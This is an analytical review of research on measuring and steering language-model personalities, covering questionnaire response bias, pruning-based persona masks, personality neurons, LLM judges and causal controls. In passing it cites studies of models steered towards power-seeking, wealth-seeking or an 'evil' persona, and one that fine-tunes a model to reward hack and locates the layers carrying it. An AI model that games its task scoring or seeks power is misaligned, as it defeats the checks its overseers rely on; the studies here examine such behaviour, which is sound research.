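Most personality questionnaires mix forward items, where agreeing means more of the trait, with reverse items, where agreeing means less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use the average answers to the two kinds of item, $R_f$ and $R_r$, to separate the trait $\theta$ from the response bias $b$:

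$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(R_f-R_r),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(R_f+R_r)-m$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 when answers run from 1 to 5. The table applies the formulas to an invented model.

| | Forward items | Reverse items | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After steering, more neurotic | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After steering, agrees more with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

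A questionnaire with only forward items would give the last two models the same score of 4.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People's average scores on forward and reverse neuroticism items correlated at −0.82, as expected if people who worry tend not to stay calm. The models' scores correlated at +0.68. Five models gave the same answer to every item. Across the five traits, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

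These percentages describe differences between unsteered models, so they would also be high if the models had similar personalities. Steering might create a trait difference large enough to outweigh the bias. But a mask or a push on neurons could also change how readily a model agrees, and only comparing its answers on forward and reverse items would reveal that.

Running the same questionnaire again won't reveal this problem. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that scores on two personality questionnaires were very stable across repeated runs and temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, so stable scores may reflect only that bias.

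### The MBTI scores

Ye and colleagues tested their masks with an MBTI questionnaire after rewording some items for clarity. They report a margin for each dimension, with positive values indicating the first letter.

| | I − E | N − S | F − T | P − J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked model | −2 | +4 | +1 | −3 |
| INFP mask | +9 | +5 | +7 | +5 |
| ENFJ mask | −3 | +1 | +9 | −4 |
| ESFJ mask | −4 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
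| INTP mask | +5 | +7 | −7 | +2 |
| INTJ mask | +3 | +3 | −7 | −12 |

All twenty margins for the masked models have the intended sign. Twelve of them would have had it without a mask, because the unmasked model already answers as an ENFJ. The best evidence in the table is the other eight, where the masks had to reverse the sign and did so every time.

Ye and colleagues write that the masks "consistently strengthen the expected polarity", but the ENFJ and INTJ masks both weakened the preference for intuition. The table shows only five of the sixteen types, all successes, although even the best setting failed on about a quarter of the types.

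They warn that some raw scores may fall because pruning changes the "absolute activation scale". This explanation is puzzling because the scores appear to count answers. In two of their other experiments, the introversion and extraversion scores always add up to 14, so the difference between them must be even. The INFP margin here is +9, so if they used the same questionnaire, at least one answer must be missing. Missing answers would also lower the raw scores. Publishing the number of valid answers would settle the question.

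Ye and colleagues acknowledge that MBTI isn't a validated test, but use it as a standard way to measure differences in style. This is reasonable if readers take the result as a change in the model's pattern of answers, not as proof that the model has an introvert's personality.

### Why naming a type is weak evidence

Ye and colleagues also asked the masked models, "What is your MBTI personality type? What is it like?" They print the answers under eight masks, and each answer names the intended type. Under the ESTJ mask, for example, the answer describes the model as an ESTJ that "can sometimes be seen as too rigid or controlling."

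The answers read like encyclopedia entries on the sixteen types, which any model trained on text about MBTI could write. A mask can pass this test just by making the right four letters more likely, because the rest of the description follows from them. The model could still respond to a party invitation exactly as it did before.

The paper contains a hint that a model can name a personality type without answering questions as that type would. Ye and colleagues list INFJ and ISTJ among the switches that fail in practice, yet the printed answers under those two masks name the right types. This isn't a direct contradiction, because the failures and the answers may come from different models or scoring rules. A better question wouldn't mention personality. They asked one such question, whether profit is a company's most important goal, and a model with a Wanda mask for wealth-seeking replied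 that it "should be the primary goal of any company", but this is a single, unscored example.

Several recent studies have compared how models describe themselves with how they behave. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers, which rules out the objection that questionnaires designed for humans cover the wrong things for models. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated a sample of the models' ordinary answers for the same habits. The self-descriptions were consistent, but their average correlation with the human ratings was only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded.

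*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on tasks that included a risky card game, resisting social pressure, and judging their own confidence. Big Five scores didn't predict behaviour on these three tasks, even when the model had just filled in the questionnaire in the same conversation. The best correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. Such scores predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations rarely above 0.20. Questions about the exact behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, predicted it much better, with an average correlation of 0.40. This correlation was much weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations, especially for giving in to social pressure.

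Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas through prompts. The models described themselves more consistently across conversations, but their behaviour did not match the descriptions any better. Nobody has run this experiment on persona masks or personality neurons. If these methods work the same way, a questionnaire would overstate their effect.

Behaviour in written scenarios seems to be a steadier measure of personality than questionnaire scores. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), the two differed by an average of 22.7 percentage points. The behaviour was consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between profiles from random halves of the scenarios. The profiles changed somewhat with the register of the conversation, and their average correlation across registers was 0.76.

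### How PersonalityBench scores open-ended answers

PersonalityBench has about 90 test questions per trait. Deng and colleagues based them on a dataset of everyday social situations and kept them separate from the questions used to find neurons. ChatGPT rates the answers and must explain each rating in at most 30 words.

Deng and colleagues don't write out a formula for combining the 1-to-5 ratings from the two ends of a trait, but reversing the ratings at the low end gives

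$$T=\bar r_{\text{up}}+(6-\bar r_{\text{down}})$$

where $\bar r_{\text{up}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{down}}$ are the average trait ratings of the answers steered up and down. The score is therefore 6 plus the gap between the two averages, whatever the model's original personality. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, an unsteered Qwen2.5-7B scored between 5.96 and 6.04 on all five traits. NPTI's average of 9.43 means a gap of 3.43 out of a possible 4.

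The sum can hide the fact that a method works in only one direction. Suppose an unsteered model rates 4 for agreeableness. A method that moves it to 5 when steering up and 3 when steering down scores 5 + 3 = 8. A method that leaves it at 4 when steering up but moves it to 2 when steering down also scores 4 + 4 = 8, although it can't make the model more agreeable. Reporting the two averages separately would solve this.

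The judge also rates only the trait the researchers are trying to change. If steering towards introversion makes the model anxious as well, the introversion score won't show it. A method's lead of 0.1 on one trait could easily come from the choice of questions. For example, NPTI's score for agreeableness is 9.64 with a variance of 0.49, which over 90 questions gives a standard error of about 0.07.

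The answers are open-ended, but they still describe what the model would feel or do in an imagined situation. Some even name the trait. One NPTI answer includes "As an introvert, I prefer quieter environments", which a judge could reward as a clear sign of introversion even if the rest of the answer were neutral.

The choice of judge can also affect the score. In Contreras's study, three LLM judges and the human raters agreed moderately about the models' habits, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the LLM judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. If a judge of extraversion is also sensitive to length, steering that only makes answers longer could raise the extraversion score.

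A questionnaire and an LLM judge can also agree while people disagree with the questionnaire. For responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely statistically significant, and responsiveness was the only one of five traits with this pattern. This result is still a reason not to treat agreement between two automatic tests as proof.

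Deng and colleagues therefore asked five people to rank the answers from five methods on 200 questions, and NPTI came first overall. People agreed fairly well on which answer showed more of a trait. Two people put a pair of answers in the same order 75 percent of the time on average, with a range of 65 to 87 percent, where random ordering would give 50. But a method can rank first even when all the answers are weak, and a caricature of an extravert may rank above a believable one.

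### Matching real people

Making a model answer like a particular person is harder. Zheng and colleagues report a test based on the IPIP-NEO-300 answers of 300 real people. The score is the sum of the average errors on the five traits, so lower is better.

| Method | Total error | Used the person's scores on a related questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| NPTI | 3.50 | Yes |
| PAS | 4.41 | Yes |
| Examples in the prompt | 5.96 | Not stated |
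| DPN-LE, weighted | 6.64 | No |
| DPN-LE | 6.75 | No |

PAS finds the attention heads most closely linked to a trait and adjusts their output. PAS and NPTI used scores from the IPIP-NEO-120, a shorter version of the same questionnaire, to guide their changes. DPN-LE did not, so the comparison isn't fair. Without any information about a person, a method can at best imitate an average person.

Zheng and colleagues attribute DPN-LE's weaker result to a trade-off between changing few neurons and matching individuals closely. The missing information could explain the result just as well. Giving DPN-LE the same short questionnaire would distinguish between the two explanations.

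DPN-LE's errors seem large. If the test measures the error on each question on a five-point scale, always choosing the middle option would give an average error of 1.2 for a person who uses all five options equally often. Over five traits that adds up to 6.0, which is lower than either DPN-LE score. This comparison is rough because real people don't answer so evenly.

Zheng and colleagues also searched for the best intervention strength on this test, which should have helped their method. The two versions of DPN-LE have identical errors on four of the five traits. This would happen if the best strength for those traits were zero, because both versions would then be the unsteered model. The paper describes the best strengths only as "trait-specific", so this is a guess. Publishing the error at zero strength would show whether steering helped at all.

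### Reading the trait from activations

Because answers depend so much on how a question is worded, some researchers measure traits inside the model. The trait-naming experiment in *Psychological Concept Neurons* shows why this can't replace testing the text the model writes. To select neurons, the researchers ranked the 60 statements of the BFI-2 questionnaire by each neuron's activation and scored each ranking by average precision. Suppose two of six statements concern extraversion, and they rank first and third by a neuron's activation. The share of extraversion statements is 1/1 through the first position and 2/3 through the third, so the average precision is the mean of the two, 0.83. If they ranked first and second, the neuron would score 1.

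Adjusting the top 30 percent of neurons changed the prediction of the probe, a classifier that predicts the trait from the model's internal state, much more easily than it changed the model's own answer. For some traits, adjusting about 4,300 neurons in layer 16 switched the probe's prediction more than 80 percent of the time, while adjusting about 138,000 across the whole model switched the answer at most about half of the time. The best method was to raise the activations of the neurons for the new trait and lower those for the original trait. Raising alone moved the probe's predictions towards the new trait, while lowering alone mostly scattered them among the other traits.

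The researchers suggest that other parts of the network dilute the push. The position of the probe probably matters too. It measures the model's state at the layer where the researchers make the change, but the answer also depends on all the later layers, which may use different information. A push can therefore change the probe's measurement a lot while having little effect on the next word.

These neurons also differ in function from the ones NPTI identifies. The BFI-2 counts statements about being quiet as extraversion items, along with statements about being sociable. A neuron that responds to both is responding to the topic of extraversion, so there is no particular reason to expect that increasing its activation would make the model more outgoing.

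Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, combine activations with a judge. Their method, PVNI, runs the model with a prompt that promotes the trait, one that discourages it and a neutral one. It averages the internal states for each prompt, giving $h_{\text{pos}}$, $h_{\text{neg}}$ and $h_{\text{neu}}$, and calculates how far the neutral state lies along the line from the negative state to the positive one:

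$$c=\frac{(h_{\text{neu}}-h_{\text{neg}})\cdot(h_{\text{pos}}-h_{\text{neg}})}{\lVert h_{\text{pos}}-h_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2},\qquad \text{score}=s_{\text{neg}}+c\,(s_{\text{pos}}-s_{\text{neg}})$$

An LLM judge rates the answers to the two trait prompts from 0 to 100, giving $s_{\text{pos}}$ and $s_{\text{neg}}$. If $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 90, $s_{\text{neg}}$ is 10, and the neutral state is halfway along the line, the score is 50.

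Ma and colleagues measured how much several models' scores varied across ten versions of each test. For the questionnaires they reworded the statements, and for the other two methods they used different questions about the same trait. The table shows the average and standard deviation for LLaMA-3-8B.

| | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Open-ended, LLM judge | PVNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
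| Extraversion | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

Rewording alone can thus move a questionnaire score by 10 points, enough to hide a modest steering effect or be mistaken for one. PVNI is by far the most stable method. But the four methods' extraversion scores for the model differ by up to 35 points, and stability doesn't show which is right, since a test that always returned 50 would be perfectly stable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their main result is lower variability, and that the absolute scores can reflect the judge's preferences.

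Researchers would also have to change PVNI before using it to measure steering. If they add the same vector to the model's state under all three prompts, the differences between the states stay the same, and so does $c$. They would have to take the positive and negative states from the unsteered model instead. The score would then reflect the added vector, whether or not the text changed.

### A minimal set of tests

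Someone who wants to know whether a mask or a set of neurons makes a model more extraverted should fix the intervention strength first, and then run at least these tests on new questions:

1. **Everyday situations.** Write about 100 questions that never mention personality, and collect answers from the unsteered model and from the model steered in each direction. Start a new conversation for every question.
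2. **A blind LLM judge.** Use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote the questions. Have it rate every answer on all five traits and on fluency without knowing how the model was steered. Report each direction separately, along with the length of the answers. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then 100 answers per condition are enough to detect a change of about 0.3 points.
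3. **Human ratings.** Ask at least two people to rate a random sample of the same answers, and check that their ratings agree with the judge's.
4. **A balanced questionnaire.** Use equal numbers of forward and reverse items, several wordings, and both orders of the answer options. Calculate the trait and the response bias separately, and count invalid answers.
5. **A task with something to count.** Ask the model to plan a free weekend, for example, and count how many people it arranges to see.

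If only the questionnaire score changes, the method has changed how the model describes itself, but there is no reason yet to expect the model to act more extraverted.

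## Testing whether the selected parts cause the change

If a mask built from introverted text makes a model act convincingly introverted, the mask may have isolated the part of the model that produces introversion, but two other explanations are possible. Removing 60 percent of the weights could damage the model enough to weaken its default helpful-assistant character, so that another character appears. In methods that push selected neurons, the push could be so strong that pushing many other neurons would have worked just as well. To rule out these explanations, researchers need controls that make changes of the same size but leave out the supposed cause.

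| Control | Question it answers | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask with the same sparsity | Does any equally large removal change the persona? | Missing from Ye and colleagues |
| Mask from neutral text, such as web pages | Does ordinary pruning change the persona? | Missing from Ye and colleagues |
| Another persona's mask | Does the persona depend on the calibration text? | Ye and colleagues, for MBTI types |
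| Restoring the removed weights | Which removals matter? | Ye and colleagues, with results for three modules |
| Random neurons, changed equally | Does the choice of neurons matter? | Tang and colleagues, for languages |

The published comparisons mostly measure how well a method works next to its competitors, not whether the selected parts cause the change. Ye and colleagues compare their masks with prompting, with adding retrieved examples to the prompt, and with fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues use two kinds of prompt, fine-tuning and two activation-steering methods as baselines, and Zheng and colleagues compare DPN-LE with prompts, PAS and NPTI. Neither Deng nor Zheng lists a random set of neurons among the baselines.

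The most informative control for a personality mask would be a mask built from neutral text, such as web pages. It uses the same scoring rule and keeps the model reasonably fluent. A random mask at 60 percent sparsity would probably reduce the model to gibberish, so we would learn little from its failure to make the model introverted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neutral mask moved the margin for introversion from −2 to +4, and the INFP mask moved it from −2 to +9. Only 5 of the INFP mask's 11 points would then come from the introverted text.

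### What the other masks already rule out

The sixteen MBTI masks are controls for one another, because they all remove the same share of the weights. If the calibration text had no influence, about one mask should match its target, since each type is the target of exactly one mask. For example, if pruning damaged the model so much that it always answered as an INFP, only the INFP mask would match. At 60 percent sparsity, 7 of the masks apparently matched their targets with Wanda and 12 with Sparse, so damage alone can't explain the results.

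The five sets of scores that Ye and colleagues publish also suggest that the masks don't simply damage the model in a way that always pushes its scores in one direction. The perceiving-minus-judging margin ranges from −12 to +5 across the five masks and averages −3, the same as for the unmasked model. The average introversion margin is +2, compared with −2 unmasked, but three of the five targets are introverts. All five masks succeeded, so scores from the failed masks might look less orderly.

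Damage to the model could still cause much of the change, with the calibration text determining its direction. Ye and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare LLaMA-2-13B's internal states under different masks.

| Pair | Layer 25 | Layer 39 |
|---|---|---|
| INFJ and INFP masks | 0.9688 | 0.9883 |
| ISTJ and ESTJ masks | 0.9609 | 0.9727 |
| Unmasked model and INFJ mask | 0.4414 | 0.8320 |
| Unmasked model and INFP mask | 0.4375 | 0.8320 |

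Either mask turns the state at layer 25 about 64 degrees away from the original, while the INFJ and INFP states are only 14 degrees apart. Most of the change is therefore common to both masks, and only a small part distinguishes the personas. A mask selected using neutral text would show whether the common part is a general effect of removing 60 percent of this model.

The switches in the first two rows fail in practice. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the small gaps between these states, and say that a switch succeeds only when the gap to the nearest neighbour is large enough. But they don't publish the similarity for any pair that switches successfully, such as INFP and ESFJ, so readers can't check whether its gap is larger. They also blame the intuition/sensing and judging/perceiving dimensions, whose opposite masks barely differ. That can't explain the second row, because ISTJ and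 ESTJ differ only in introversion, the dimension with the most distinct masks.

The ICML 2026 paper *Tracing the Persona Circuit* offers some independent support for the idea that a weaker assistant persona lets other characters through. It argues that models drift out of character in long conversations because the requested personality is often still present inside the model but too weak to overcome the assistant-like default. The researchers strengthened the character signal, but by the same reasoning, weakening the default should also help.

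If masks worked mainly by weakening the assistant, they should have a larger effect on a model with a well-trained assistant. Ye and colleagues tested wealth-seeking masks on two versions of LLaMA-2-13B, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned one trained further to follow requests. The instruction-tuned version scored higher with all four kinds of mask, by 0.5 to 5 points. This fits the explanation, but the instruction-tuned model may also have started higher, since they don't report either version's score without a mask.

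If a mask damaged the model so badly that it only guessed, its power-seeking score could still rise. When Ye and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2-13B to seek power, it chose the intended answer only 41 percent of the time, and the plain masks raised that to about the level of guessing. But guessing can't explain the 66 percent that the best contrastive mask reached for wealth-seeking, or the scores of 84.5 and above on the hallucination test.

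### Restoring one module at a time

Ye and colleagues offer one experiment as direct evidence of cause. They applied the INFP mask to LLaMA-3-8B, which answers as an ENFJ when unmasked. They restored the removed weights in one module (a single weight matrix) and left the mask on everywhere else. If the model moved back towards ENFJ, they concluded that the restored module had contributed to the INFP answers. The table shows all their published results.

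| Version of the model | Introversion / extraversion | Sensing / intuition | Thinking / feeling | Perceiving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFP mask on every module | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| Layer 0 attention, query matrix restored | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| Layer 3 MLP, gate matrix restored | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
| Layer 25 MLP, down matrix restored | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

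Restoring one matrix in layer 3 changed the model from clearly perceiving to clearly judging, even though that matrix is one of 224 and holds less than 1 percent of the masked weights. Restoring the query matrix in layer 0 changed no score by more than 2 points, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores move when nothing important changes.

Ye and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the masked weights in such a layer as "causally necessary for encoding INFP". With layer 3 restored, the model still answers as an introverted, intuitive, feeling type, so removing those weights was necessary for only one of the four letters. A different mask might also produce all four letters without changing layer 3.

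The experiment also tests the wrong weights for a claim about the sub-network, because it adds back the weights the mask removed. The result shows that the removed weights in layer 3 made the model less like an INFP, but not that the remaining weights produce the INFP persona. To test that, researchers could start with the complete model, delete only the weights that are in the INFP mask but not in the ENFJ mask, and prompt the model to play each type. If those weights produce the INFP persona, the model should play an INFP badly but still play an ENFJ as well as it did before.

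The effect is also less specific than Ye and colleagues suggest when they describe "dimension-specific reversions toward ENFJ". Restoring layer 3 moved all four dimensions, by 3, 4, 6 and 9 points. The change in thinking/feeling can't be a return to the original type, because INFP and ENFJ are both feeling types. Judging also overshot its original level, which shouldn't happen in a partial return. It leads perceiving by 7 points with layer 3 restored, but by only 1 or 3 in the two sets of scores they publish for an unmasked ENFJ model.

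A simpler explanation is that layer 3 affects every layer after it. The 28 later blocks still have their masks, and restoring the gate matrix changes their inputs. To check this, researchers could restore the same matrix under the ESFJ mask. If that disrupted the ESFJ answers just as much, layer 3 would be important in general and not particularly tied to INFP.

Module size is another confound. The experiment is supposed to show that MLP modules matter and attention modules mostly don't, but the gate matrix has 3.5 times as many weights as the query matrix. A fair comparison would restore the same number of weights in each. It would also include results for all 224 modules, since readers can't judge from three selected rows how unusual layer 3 is.

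*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives an example of a fuller test. Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3-4B model to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored, which is called reward hacking. They then replaced its internal state with that of the model before fine-tuning, one layer at a time and only at certain tokens before the answer. This reduced reward hacking in roughly layers 11 to 19 but had no effect in layers 0 to 8 or 20 to 35. The result is convincing because the many layers with no effect show that not every disturbance reduces the behaviour. It doesn't carry over to persona masks, because the experiment restored activations instead of weights and the behaviour came from fine-tuning.

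### How much the masks overlap

If personas have their own sub-networks, related personas should share more weights than opposite ones. For MBTI, Ye and colleagues report the share of positions where two masks differ. For power-seeking and wealth-seeking, they report the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for disjoint masks to 1 for identical masks.

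Either number needs a baseline, because random masks overlap too. If each mask keeps a share $k$ of the weights at random, both keep $k^2$ and at least one keeps $2k-k^2$, so the expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{random}}=\frac{k^2}{2k-k^2}=\frac{k}{2-k}$$

At 60 percent sparsity $k$ is 0.4, which gives 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. The two measures are also easy to convert. If two masks of equal size differ at a share $D$ of positions, then

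$$J=\frac{k-D/2}{k+D/2}$$

The table puts all the pairs on both scales, assuming 60 percent sparsity throughout.

| Pair | Jaccard overlap | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Introversion and extraversion | 0.97 | 1.34% |
| Feeling and thinking | 0.97 | 1.08% |
| Judging and perceiving | 0.98 | 0.76% |
| Intuition and sensing | 0.98 | 0.75% |
| Power- and wealth-seeking, Wanda | 0.40 | 34% |
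| Two random masks | 0.25 | 48% |
| Power- and wealth-seeking, Sparse | 0.24 | 49% |
| Power- and wealth-seeking, contrastive Wanda | 0.18 | 55% |
| Power- and wealth-seeking, contrastive Sparse | 0.16 | 58% |

Opposite personality types share nearly all their weights, while power-seeking and wealth-seeking share less than half, the reverse of what one would expect. Ye and colleagues say the overlap between power-seeking and wealth-seeking confirms their similarity, but it is higher than chance only with Wanda. It is no higher than chance with Sparse and below chance with contrastive pruning.

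Different sparsities can't reconcile the two figures. Masks that differ at 1.34 percent of positions would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.40 only if they kept 1.6 percent of the weights, and Ye and colleagues tested no masks that kept less than 20 percent.

The calibration texts probably explain some of the gap. The MBTI texts may share much of their wording across types, while the texts on power and wealth cover different subjects. But the gap seems too large for this to explain all of it. In a rough model, the weights in a row follow a bell curve and the input channels are equally active on average. Wanda masks would then differ at 1.34 percent of positions if a typical channel's activity differed by about 4 percent between the two texts. For the masks to differ at 34 percent of positions, a typical channel would have to be several times more active on one text than on the other, which is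 hard to believe of two sets of English sentences.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the two sets of numbers describe different things. For example, the Jaccard figures might compare only the highest-scoring weights, or masks from different models. Contrastive pruning is supposed to produce disjoint masks, so contrasting power-seeking directly with wealth-seeking should give an overlap of exactly 0. The masks behind the contrastive figures presumably come from separate contrasts, one between power-seeking and power-rejecting text and the other between wealth-seeking and wealth-rejecting text. Checking the masks would settle both questions. Until someone does, neither set of figures is good evidence of how separate the personas are.

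Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* analysed eight personas in Gemma-2-2B using sparse autoencoder features instead of weights. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 characteristic features, and the personas shared 21.3 percent of their features on average, with Jaccard overlaps between 0.159 and 0.271. A sparse autoencoder typically has many thousands of features, so random sets of this size would hardly overlap. An overlap of about 0.2 is therefore well above chance here, although it would be below chance for masks that keep 40 percent of the weights.

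### Pushing every neuron in a model

When a neuron method changes a model's character, the rival explanation is that a strong enough push on almost any neurons would do the same. The website *Neuron Persona Library* provides a rough base rate. Its creators pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B up and then down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each push. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up. Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

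Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by its activation. The researchers added that vector directly, scaled to 1.25 times the state's typical length. This is a very large push. If the vector is roughly at right angles to the state, it turns the state by about 51 degrees. When the reply was incoherent, they retried at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 times the typical length and kept the coherent reply from the strongest push. They needed more than two attempts per reply on average.

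The survey shows that an unusual reply after pushing a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is related to personality. DPN-LE selects 1,424 neurons on average, and someone who pushed that many random neurons this hard would expect about 55 non-AI identities from the upward pushes alone.

The base rate has limits, some of which the creators list. They used only one question, which asks directly about identity. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when they processed the same prompt in a different batch. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in three different batch arrangements. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. The 3.9 percent also counts any identity, so the chance of producing one chosen trait must be much lower.

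Unlike the survey, NPTI and DPN-LE change many neurons at once, by amounts based on each neuron's normal activity. PersonalityBench provides a partial control, because a method scores well only when steering up and steering down produce different answers in the intended directions. Changing random neurons would shift answers the wrong way about half the time and average around 6 out of 10, the score of an unsteered model. Scores above 9 therefore show that the selected neurons, or the signs of the changes, carry information about the trait.

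This still leaves open whether the selected neurons are special. In one layer of LLaMA-3-8B, 40.5 percent of the neurons separate high from low openness by a wide margin, and DPN-LE uses about 70 of them. A good control would pick other neurons from that 40.5 percent, push each in the direction of its own high-low difference, and adjust the strength until the total change in the internal state matches DPN-LE's. If these neurons worked as well, the trait would be spread widely, and DPN-LE would have chosen a convenient sample of the neurons involved. If they did much worse, Zheng and colleagues would have better grounds for calling their selection personality-specific.

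### Whether neurons have one job or several

Even if pushing a neuron causes extraverted answers, the neuron may have other functions. Zheng and colleagues base their claim that neurons are multifunctional on plots that compress each layer's activations into two dimensions. High-trait and low-trait prompts form separate clusters, and the researchers infer that neurons in the area where the clusters meet serve both personality and general knowledge. But each point in the plots represents a prompt, so a point between the clusters shows that the prompt's activations are ambiguous as a whole, not what any single neuron does.

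The usual argument that some neurons have several functions is that many respond to inputs that seem unrelated, a property called polysemanticity. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't by itself confirm it.

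Several studies in 2026 challenged the view that neurons are a poor unit to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed partly because neurons seemed too tangled. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 percent have two related ones.

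On this account, apparent mixtures mostly result from growth. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Goodfire, November 2026). It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although some were polysemantic. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95 percent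 accuracy.

In the same month, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguished what makes a neuron fire from what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the Gospel writer, and in both cases it contributes the name John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that neurons chosen partly for what they contribute steer models about as well as trained methods do.

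The dispute continues. A reply that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counted how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9 percent. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. When inneratom-ai also counted an always-active part of the Goodfire model that the original test had left alone, the share kept under the same rule rose from about 8 to 18 percent. These results concern how many neurons a model uses, not how many jobs each neuron has, and a test of the 90 percent estimate is still to come.

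A neuron with a single function can still affect many kinds of answer. The John neuron contributes to text about both computer security and the Bible. A neuron that contributes words about friendship could likewise contribute to both an extraverted reply and a factual summary of a sociology paper. So even if Cammarata is right, Zheng and colleagues could also be right that changing personality neurons interferes with general knowledge.

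The newer work also raises doubts about how NPTI selects and pushes neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd. NPTI counts a neuron as active whenever its gate output is above zero, so if the finding holds for LLaMA-3-8B, most of the activations it counts have little effect on the model. The sign of the activation also matters. The John neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so pushing the activation up would make the model less likely to produce the name.

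### Where in the model personas appear

Researchers can also look for a persona sub-network by finding which layers distinguish the personas. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) ran statements through three models. The statements matched or didn't match fourteen personas, covering the Big Five personality traits, five ethical theories and four political views. The models' internal states for the two kinds of statement separated strongly only in the last third of the layers, and most clearly in the last one. In LLaMA-3-8B's last layer, the ethical personas overlapped most, sharing 17.6 percent of the numbers in the internal state. The political personas were more distinct, and each had between 2.1 and 5.5 percent of the numbers uniquely associated with it.

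Two other studies point to earlier layers. Zheng and colleagues saw high and low traits separate starting at layer 12 of 32 in the same LLaMA model. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the direction for an "evil" persona changed sharply after a single attention layer (layer 14 in a Llama model and layer 20 in a Qwen model) and then stayed constant. Intervening at that layer also made the persona much stronger. Murugan, however, found the characteristic features of personas in layers 21 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the end of the model.

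These findings conflict less than they seem to. Each block adds its output to a running total, so a difference between personas that arises in the middle of the model is normally still there at the end. Cintas and colleagues recorded activations without changing them, so their results show where personas are easiest to tell apart, not where a change would have the most effect. Those results are consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that steering the middle layers had the most effect.

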